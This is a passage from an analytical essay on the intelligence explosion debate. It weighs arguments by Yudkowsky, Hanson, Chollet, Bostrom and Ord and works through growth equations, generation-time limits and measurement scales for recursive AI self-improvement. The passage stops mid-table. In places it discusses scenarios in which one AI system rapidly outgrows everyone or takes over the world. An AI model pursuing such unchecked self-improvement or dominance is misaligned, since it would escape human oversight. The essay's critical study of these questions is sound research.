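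Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful form of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings. But they argue that nobody can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices, since two equally plausible ways of weighting the tasks can give very different scores. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others. They observe that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a single ordering. Something else could, such as the rate at which an AI system finds better training methods, but proponents would then have to specify and measure it. Bostrom's scale illustrates the conclusion but provides very little independent support for it.

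### Speed, copying and games

The physical advantages of software are much harder to dispute. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after it fires, while a processor performs billions of operations a second. Engineers can copy a trained program in full, but every newborn human has to learn everything from the beginning. Groups of people also combine their thinking badly. Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people coordinating online under four chess masters.

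Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much faster AI would progress if researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not run any new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. Even as a guess, this is an important concession, since waiting would cancel 95% of the speed-up. Elsewhere he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, remarking that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

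Hanson accepted the advantages of silicon too, but he objected that every competing team would have them, so they would not put one machine ahead of the rest. His objection counts against a takeover by a single project but not against fast progress overall. The intuitions about speed and copying are the best supported, and they make it likely that research would accelerate once machines could do it. They don't show that each new generation would be smarter than the last, because if a researcher is stuck on a problem, a thousand copies of that researcher may be stuck on it too.

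DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without the large store of human games its predecessor had started from, and within three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor the accumulated knowledge of a whole civilisation of players limits what a machine can do. He sees no strong reason why another program could not do the same with reasoning or scientific research.

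Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, warns against reading too much into such results. AlphaZero, the more general successor, became superhuman at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with less than 24 hours of practice at each, but only after decades of work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. It beat the chess program Stockfish in 28 games out of 100 and drew the other 72, a clear advance but not a great leap. Games also give a program an exact signal of whether it has won, which research problems seldom do. Yudkowsky acknowledges a more basic difficulty, that no machine improved its own design in the Go result. AlphaGo Zero became a better player, but people designed its successor. The games are strong evidence that human level is not a natural stopping point, but they are almost no evidence that being better at a game makes a program better at building players.

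### Returns on reinvestment

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tries to go beyond these comparisons by asking how large a return an AI gets when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking. His example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Had *k* reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The size of the return and the delay before it arrives therefore both matter.

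He then describes three possibilities for AI:

| Return on thinking | Name | Reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each further gain costs exponentially more effort | Millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one, and life goes on much as before |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AIs join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, giving people some chance to react |
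| *k* well above 1, with short delays | Intelligence explosion | An AI can reinvest in its own mind, which people have never been able to do | One system or group of systems quickly outgrows everyone |

In the fizzle scenario, an AI that does an amount of work *w* gains only the natural logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to the original work and tries again, it gains 6.915. Further rounds leave the third decimal place unchanged, so the AI makes almost no progress even though it improves itself at every step.

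Yudkowsky expects an explosion because of what he calls folding in. Natural selection pushed on brains with roughly constant force, and intelligence seems to have risen steadily or a little faster. In an AI that redesigns itself, the force of the push would depend on how intelligent the system already was. A constant push that adds ten points of ability a year produces a straight line. If the push grows in proportion to ability, a system that gains 10 points a year at 100 will gain 20 a year at 200 and 40 a year at 400, which is exponential growth. He expects most systems either to stall without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with few in between.

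This is the best version of the intuition, and it properly uses the chimpanzee evidence as data about how hard minds are to improve. But it assumes that engineers face the same difficulty curve as evolution did. Yudkowsky thinks the two curves almost certainly differ, and he treats how they are related as an open question. He calls his core argument "naive", meaning that a more sophisticated analysis might still confirm it.

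He also argues that the human mind is poorly designed, so there must be room for improvement. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting predators. In 2008 he suggested that correcting such flaws could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The flaws show that better minds are possible, but not how hard they are to find, and the paper gives no value for *k*. Studies of research productivity have since provided some of the data needed to estimate it.

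### One machine against the world economy

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that progress comes from whole economies. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to emerge once it can dominate most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that Engelbart had the key insights, but that tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

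Yudkowsky answered in the title of a post that Engelbart was "insufficiently recursive". Better tools helped Engelbart's team work, but they did not make its members more intelligent. The same reply applies to an example that Vinding takes from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel uses its latest chips to design the next ones, yet its growth has slowed as it has got larger. Intel's engineers do not double in speed with each new chip, whereas an AI doing their job might. Yudkowsky's distinction is fair, and it explained why these precedents might not apply, but he had no better precedent to offer because nobody had yet seen the kind of recursion he was describing.

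By the end of the debate, Hanson thought there was "just not much there" at the core of the argument. He understood it to claim that a machine would go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that this would mean increasing its capability by more than twenty powers of ten, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said that this was not his claim. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, after which its capability would grow by perhaps two to six powers of ten before it could build advanced nanotechnology. Hanson also distrusted simple feedback equations, because in a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up while others get in the way, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

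Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which past events to learn from. Hanson said in a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that he relied most on abstractions from the economic growth literature. He compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the origin of life and of human minds. Yudkowsky later complained that such disputes end with each side "taking my reference class and going home". When they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the audience's votes went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 against him, and many more people were undecided at the end.

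Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every month to every year, which most people would regard as an explosion. He argues mainly against the idea that a lone machine in a basement could set one off, and events have favoured him on that point. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected the critical step to be a first working prototype on a two-gigahertz processor, but the leading systems of the 2020s came from large companies with enormous amounts of computing power. Hanson was less accurate about architecture. He had pointed to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast body of knowledge, as a sign that content mattered far more than design, but the successful systems combined a few general designs with a vast amount of content.

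### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning software, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. As the MIRI reply quotes him, he rejected the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve separately from its situation. He argued that human intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, that children who grow up without human company do not develop it, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, so one AI could no more build a better one alone than a single person could. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, and that its progress is roughly linear because bottlenecks and rising costs absorb the gains.

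He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered with an example about predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for only one kind of coin. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). It learns to predict almost any biased coin, but it can't spot a pattern such as strictly alternating heads and tails, which a person can. Each predictor handles more kinds of sequence than the one before. All of them would fail in a universe without regularities, but that doesn't matter because ours has them. In the same practical sense, people are more general than octopuses, which cannot function on the Moon.

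This settles the objection based on the theorem. Yudkowsky also replies that proving a machine needs some experience does not prove that it needs a lot. That is true, but he has not proved that it needs only a little. Kelly sees a mistake here that he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Living cells take time to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. This problem affects AI research less than biology because AI experiments run on computers, but they still take time and computing power.

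Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about the history of science than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky found it odd to describe the progress of the past 10,000 years as linear, given the exponential growth of the world economy. But he broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science has progressed linearly, and blamed this on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified machine. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence, but thought that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. He also thought that simulating even average people in greater numbers and at higher speed would accelerate it further, though he expected the actual acceleration to come from better tools, without any need for artificial geniuses.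 Chollet's objection therefore succeeds against a mind that improves by thought alone, but does not rule out a fast explosion in a machine with plenty of data, computers and human knowledge.

### One word with several meanings

In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a later interview, Chollet says that the idea of an explosion rests on an implicit definition of intelligence. Other critics more specifically accuse proponents of equivocation, which means using one word in different senses so that an argument appears to hold together. The argument would go as follows. The machine is more intelligent than people, in the sense that it does better at many tasks. More intelligence means more power to design minds, so it designs a more intelligent machine. More intelligence also means more power to achieve any goal, so the new machine can achieve whatever goals it has. Each step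 is plausible under its own sense of "intelligence", but doing better at many tasks does not guarantee the ability to design minds or to achieve any goal.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" in two senses. On the essay's reading, Bostrom sometimes means the whole range of human cognitive skills, so a superintelligence would be good at AI design too. But when he argues that intelligence will grow in proportion to itself, he treats it as a single quantity. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there may be no single quantity to put into the equation, and if it is a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI. A commenter replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account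 for most human reasoning. Either claim would rescue the argument, but someone would have to show that minds work that way.

Vinding objects to the assumption that better thinking means achieving more. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. Much of the world's energy technology already runs at 15 to 40% of its maximum physical efficiency, so even brilliant engineers could double that efficiency only once or twice. They could build more power stations, but that takes materials, energy and time. If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, a more intelligent machine achieves more by definition, but it doesn't follow that a machine with better cognitive skills is more intelligent in that sense.

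Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting computation. This makes achievement part of what intelligence means, and he admits that the definition may not suit the study of intelligence explosions. In the 2011 debate, Hanson complained that "intelligence" had become a name for "betterness", a vast range of things that people value, like whatever makes New York a good city. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine that does a particular job. If he is right, intelligence is something engineers can find and improve, whereas on Hanson's view they would have to improve thousands of things separately.

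Most one-sentence versions of the argument equivocate about what intelligence means. A careful proponent can avoid this by choosing one meaning and defending each link of the argument with it. The most promising choice is probably the narrowest, the ability to do AI research, because people can test it directly without settling what intelligence is or how to rank animals by it. The proponent then has to say how strongly a given level of research ability speeds up its own improvement, and so what shape the growth curve takes.

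## How growth equations produce an explosion, or fail to

A model of self-improvement needs an equation for how fast a system improves at each level of ability. That equation determines whether ability levels off, climbs steadily or goes to infinity on a definite date. Several such equations are in use, and their results differ widely.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of progress as a ratio:

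rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, whether from the system itself, its developers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. Predicting growth from the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance requires specifying how both change. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially.

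To get something faster, Bostrom lets recalcitrance fall. Suppose that people put in a constant effort *c*, and that the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. If constant effort keeps buying larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, *I*. Bostrom then assumes that it goes on falling in this way after the "crossover", the point where the machine contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else put together. From then on,

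rate of change of *I* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The bracket is the combined effort, and multiplying by *I* is the same as dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/*I*. Intelligence therefore enters the equation twice, because a more intelligent machine supplies more effort and each unit of effort also achieves more. Either effect alone would give exponential growth, but together they make intelligence infinite in a finite time. In Thorstad's timetable, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Nearly all the growth comes at the end, since after 15 months the machine is only about eight times as intelligent as it was at the crossover.

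MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, points out that he called the equations "intended for illustration only" and treated one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification. He also expected the model to fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He wanted to illustrate a weaker claim, that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the feedback makes progress faster than it would otherwise have been. This claim is much easier to accept, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite in a finite time. The 18-month figure depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall, and Thorstad disputes the reading of history behind that assumption.

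### One exponent and three kinds of growth

Most recent models use a simpler equation:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ʳ

Here *A* is a measure of capability, *k* sets the pace, and the returns exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ʳ, which is about 1.4 when *r* is 0.5, 2 when *r* is 1, and 4 when *r* is 2. Bostrom's model approaches the case *r* = 2 as the machine's own effort becomes much larger than everyone else's.

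The solution comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes. If *A* starts at *A*₀ and *r* is not exactly 1, then at time *t*

*A* = [*A*₀^(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

When *r* is below 1, the square bracket keeps growing and *A* rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. With *r* = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with *r* = 0.5 it eventually rises roughly as the square of time. When *r* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential *A*₀ × e^(*kt*), whose percentage growth rate never changes. When *r* is above 1, the term (1 − *r*)*kt* is negative, so the bracket shrinks. The outer exponent is negative too, so *A* goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at

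*t* = 1 ÷ [(*r* − 1) × *k* × *A*₀^(*r* − 1)]

With *k* = 1 per year and *A* starting at 1, the three cases develop as follows:

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After a tenth of a year, the highest figure is less than 1% above the lowest, a difference too small for any realistic measurement of AI capability to detect. The cases diverge later because their doubling times follow different patterns. With *r* = 2, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a year. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes about 8.3 months. With *r* = 0.5, the first takes about ten months and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before.

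The line at *r* = 1 matters less in practice than it seems to, because the explosion may be a long way off if *r* is only slightly above 1. With the same *k* and starting point, it takes two years when *r* is 1.5, ten years when *r* is 1.1 and a century when *r* is 1.01. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives an odd result from this: if *r* is unknown and could lie anywhere just above 1, the average waiting time for the explosion is infinite, even assuming an explosion is certain.

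Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the pace *k* and on how far capability has to grow, as well as on *r*. With *r* = 1 and *k* = 10 per year, capability grows about 22,000-fold in a year, which anyone would call an explosion, though the curve never reaches infinity.

### When improvement follows the logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a counter-model in a 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He began by pointing out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but too slowly to count as a wealth explosion. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but people's happiness had not grown in proportion.

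Felten then turned to computer chess. From the 1980s onwards, the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, although the hardware and the algorithms were both improving exponentially. Perhaps designing machines is like chess, so that exponential increases in the designer's intelligence bring only steady increases in its performance as a designer. In that case,

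rate of improvement = *k* × log(intelligence)

If intelligence rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the rate of improvement only doubles. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly as *T* × log *T*, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found this kind of diminishing return "very plausible" for machine design, but said nobody could know for sure.

The counter-model fits Good's definition. In it, a smarter machine designs a better one and each generation improves faster than the last, yet no explosion occurs, so Good's "unquestionably" does not follow from his premises. As a prediction, though, the counter-model has little more evidence behind it than Bostrom's model, since it rests on one game and on a guess that designing machines resembles playing that game.

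### Where economists get the exponent

Several models of AI progress take *r* from the economics of research. Ord traces them to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new technology:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the researchers multiplies their output by about 1.6. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones explained the exponential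 growth of real economies by population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* now measure how efficiently their software uses computers. The amount of AI labour is then computing power multiplied by efficiency, *L* = *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same machines. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

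rate of improvement = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the power-law equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. The exponent is above 1 when *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work. With *λ* = 0.7, a *β* of 0.5 gives *r* = 1.2 and a finite-time singularity, while a *β* of 0.9 gives *r* = 0.8 and a falling percentage growth rate. Li and colleagues, among others, use *r* for the ratio *λ*/*β* instead. The ratio passes 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. One published estimate of the ratio has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, so either outcome is possible.

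Multiplying the whole right-hand side by a constant changes the pace of growth but does not change *r*. For example, always assigning 30% of a company's AI labour to safety work would delay the singularity but not prevent it. Li and colleagues calculate that preventing it would require a share that keeps rising with capability. With their illustrative values, the share would have to reach 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times for growth to be exponential instead.

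The efficiency *A* in this derivation measures how little compute it takes to run an AI researcher. The process ends with vastly more artificial researchers, or much faster ones, but each is no more intelligent than the first. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and says that modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the labour model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that produced more progress. This seems right if extra researchers always help to the same degree. But *λ* in the equation is the same for a billion researchers as for a thousand, and if progress came to depend on an idea that no human-level researcher would have, further copies would add very little.

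### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth that eventually outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord asked whether this holds for feedback in general or only for power laws. He let the rate of improvement be any positive function of capability, *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* then takes time d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), and adding up these times over every level from the starting point upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity. If the total is finite, the growth has a finite-time singularity. Outpacing every exponential is a weaker condition, which requires only that *f*(*A*) ÷ *A* rises without limit.

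Some functions meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one. The simplest is *f*(*A*) = *A* × log *A*, which makes the exponent itself grow exponentially. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but *A* is finite on every date. If *A* starts at 10 and time is measured in years, *A* reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two, and 120 billion billion after three.

| Rate of improvement | Growth of *A* over time | Infinite at a definite date? |
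|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| log *A* | Barely faster than a straight line | No |
| √*A* | Roughly the square of time | No |
| *A* | Exponential | No |
| *A* × log *A* | Exponential in the exponent | No |
| *A*² | Hyperbola | Yes |
| e^*A* | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment, then vertical | Yes |

Ord suggests that *A* × log *A* could arise if, for example, *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because every researcher benefits a little from everyone else's results. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In equations with continuous improvement, such functions fall in a very narrow range between those that produce exponential growth and those that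 reach infinity in a finite time. Ord says he would treat them as a footnote if improvement really were continuous.

### Generation time

But AI does not improve continuously. A laboratory must design, train, test and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. The equations above leave out this wait. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for instance, derives its continuous model from a step-by-step one by letting the gap between updates shrink to zero. This simplification is often harmless when the steps are short, but in AI development they can last months or years. Ord gives the example of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice.

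A small example shows how much the wait matters. Suppose again that *r* = 2, with *k* = 1 per year and *A* starting at 1, but each improvement takes effect only at the end of the year. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The percentage gain is larger every year, but *A* is only 2 at the end of the first year. The continuous version has already reached infinity by then, because it compounds the gains infinitely often. If the improvements take effect every tenth of a year, *A* is about 6 at that point.

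Ord proves a theorem about when such a process can reach infinity, given the generation time, or length, of each round. It does so by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that all of them, added together, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
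- The gains, added together, exceed every limit.

The proof has two cases. If only finitely many rounds fit into the available time, and each adds a finite amount, the total gain is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit and the gains have no limit, *A* passes every level before the time is up. A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them holds. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, has no limit, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

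Solomonoff's speed explosion meets the Zeno condition because each doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next. Moravec later found that speed need not double every time to meet the condition. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds last 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first round. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times the length of the first round. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical, because real chip generations have needed ever more researchers and capital, and there is a limit to how quickly anyone can build a new kind of chip.

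A minimum generation time rules out a finite-time singularity. If no generation can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite gains add up to a finite gain. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds the model in seconds. But fast loops like this affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and they would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

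A falling doubling time can wrongly suggest that growth is about to become infinite. In the year-by-year example above, the doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about 67 days in the fourth and keeps falling towards zero, even though the generation time never changes.

Other models with a built-in delay lead to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents a singularity in their model, whatever the value of *r*. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months, so a system at 100 times its starting level would reach about 10,000 times that level after six months and 100 million times after a year. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses the ratio of how much each gain in AI raises the productivity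 of later research to how much harder the next gain becomes. If that ratio is 2 and the development cycle lasts six months, a small extra gain can at most double every six months. More researchers and computers bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise the limit.

Ord expects any explosion to go through several phases. Growth starts as an ordinary exponential driven by human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, then levels off as the system approaches some limit. Ord assumes that each round improves capability by about the same percentage, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in another form.

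Self-improvement could still be fast. If each round took a month and doubled capability, a year would bring a 4,096-fold increase. Ord adds that even running human-speed progress ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers. Almost nobody in the debate expected the literal infinity that the theorem refutes. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what to measure, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

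### What early measurements can show

Ord points out that a growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability, *A*, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in a year but never reach infinity. Under the power-law equation, by contrast, a rising growth rate means that *r* is above 1 and a singularity is coming.

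Ord proves more generally that whether a process has a finite-time singularity depends on the rate of improvement at every level of capability. Measurements cover only a limited range. Two processes can have identical returns until capability has grown a millionfold, after which one explodes and the other grows linearly. Returns above *r* = 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion, and returns below it are evidence against one, but neither is conclusive unless we know the rest of the curve. Near the borderline, the outcome also depends on tiny differences that measurements of AI capability are much too rough to detect.

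The objection is strongest against predictions of infinity. It is weaker against the practical claim, because superintelligence lies at some finite level and measurements would have to extend only that far, although existing measurements still fall short of it.

Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth under the most favourable conditions. Their hypothetical observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting rate of progress and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. For an explosion that would take about a year and a half, the answer depends on the size of the improvements. If each one raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them to decide with a 5% chance of error, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the explosion. If each one doubles capability,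 the observer needs only nine, but these take more than 17 months and leave less than two, because large improvements are rarer. A real observer would have much less information, and Li and colleagues stress that these figures are not forecasts.

Fast progress is not a reliable sign of a feedback loop. Burtsev shows that a large research effort can produce rapid gains even as the effect of each gain on later ones fades. A self-amplifying loop, meanwhile, can at first be too slow to notice. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure, over several development cycles, how much each improvement raises later research productivity and how fast the work is getting harder.

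Human population growth shows that a hyperbola can fit past data well and still fail to predict later growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

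### The choice of scale

Another problem with Felten's chess example is that the apparent rate of progress depends on how strength is measured. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player will beat another. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 40 points every year, it will be a 10-to-1 favourite against its original version after ten years, a 100-to-1 favourite after twenty and a 1,000-to-1 favourite after thirty. Its progress is therefore linear in Elo but exponential in odds, and Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer one description.

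Thorstad uses similar evidence to argue that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Ord's point weakens the results for the two games, which the survey measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning. The other three results need a separate answer, because the accuracy of a weather forecast, for example, is not a logarithm of odds. But anyone who relies on those three still has to explain why their scales are the right ones for measuring the ability to design AI.

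The ambiguity also affects Felten's equation. Suppose he is right that a machine's performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, *A*. If each unit of performance adds a fixed number of points to the next machine's intelligence, growth is barely faster than a straight line. If each unit adds a fixed percentage instead, the rate of improvement becomes *k* × *A* × log *A*, and intelligence follows the curve Ord describes, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The chess record is equally compatible with both assumptions.

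Chalmers had already worried that his argument would fail on a rescaled measure of intelligence. Ord answers part of this worry by showing that if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Switching between the two scales therefore cannot create or remove a finite-time singularity, but it can change whether growth counts as super-exponential. Ord also thinks a true singularity is unlikely, so the description that holds on both scales probably won't apply.

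Some infinities come from the scale used to measure something. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A machine that has a 1% chance of failing in any hour runs for about 100 hours between failures, and cutting the chance to 0.01% raises this to 10,000 hours. If the machine never fails, the time is infinite, but its hourly reliability has only gone from 99.99% to 100%. Ord compares this to the early mathematics of black holes, in which physicists found an infinity at the outer boundary and took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

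One of the most widely used measures of AI progress behaves similarly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, perhaps faster. An infinite horizon would mean that the model never fails at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the task. The model could still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. A time horizon heading for infinity is therefore not evidence of unlimited intelligence. Ord similarly warns that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce good results in fields with no clear way to score an answer.

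### How far the equation decides the answer

Bostrom's model can show how much depends on what we assume about recalcitrance after the crossover. The three versions below differ only in that assumption. They share the 18-month doubling time before the crossover, the constant outside effort and the machine's growing contribution, so they have the same past and are improving at the same speed at the crossover.

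| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Intelligence 18 months later, compared with the crossover | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling, in inverse proportion to intelligence | Infinite | Just under 18 months |
| Stays where it was | 3 times | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 2.1 times | About 2,100 years |

These versions are identical until the crossover, so no earlier data could favor one over another. The difference between 18 months and two thousand years comes entirely from a guess about how hard AI research will be once machines do most of it.

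The form of the equation matters as well as the numbers in it. The power law rules out the outcome Ord considers most likely, in which growth outruns every exponential for a while but never approaches infinity. Anyone who adopts Felten's logarithm has ruled out an explosion before looking at any evidence about AI. Continuous equations of either kind also assume a generation time of zero, though people who use them usually don't say so.

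The equations are still useful because they turn a vague disagreement into one about three quantities: how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much a larger research force helps, and how short a development cycle can become. A modeller who has measured all three in today's laboratories must still assume these values will stay roughly the same until machines are far more intelligent than people.

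## The charge that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, so the complaint that the conclusion was there from the start applies to every valid argument and doesn't by itself identify a fault. An argument is circular only if it has a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. Critics of the intelligence explosion argument use "circular" more loosely, for at least four faults that need different remedies.

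### Four faults with one name

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The definition contains the conclusion | "A superintelligence is a machine that improves itself without limit, so a superintelligence will improve itself without limit." | Evidence that some machine will meet the definition |
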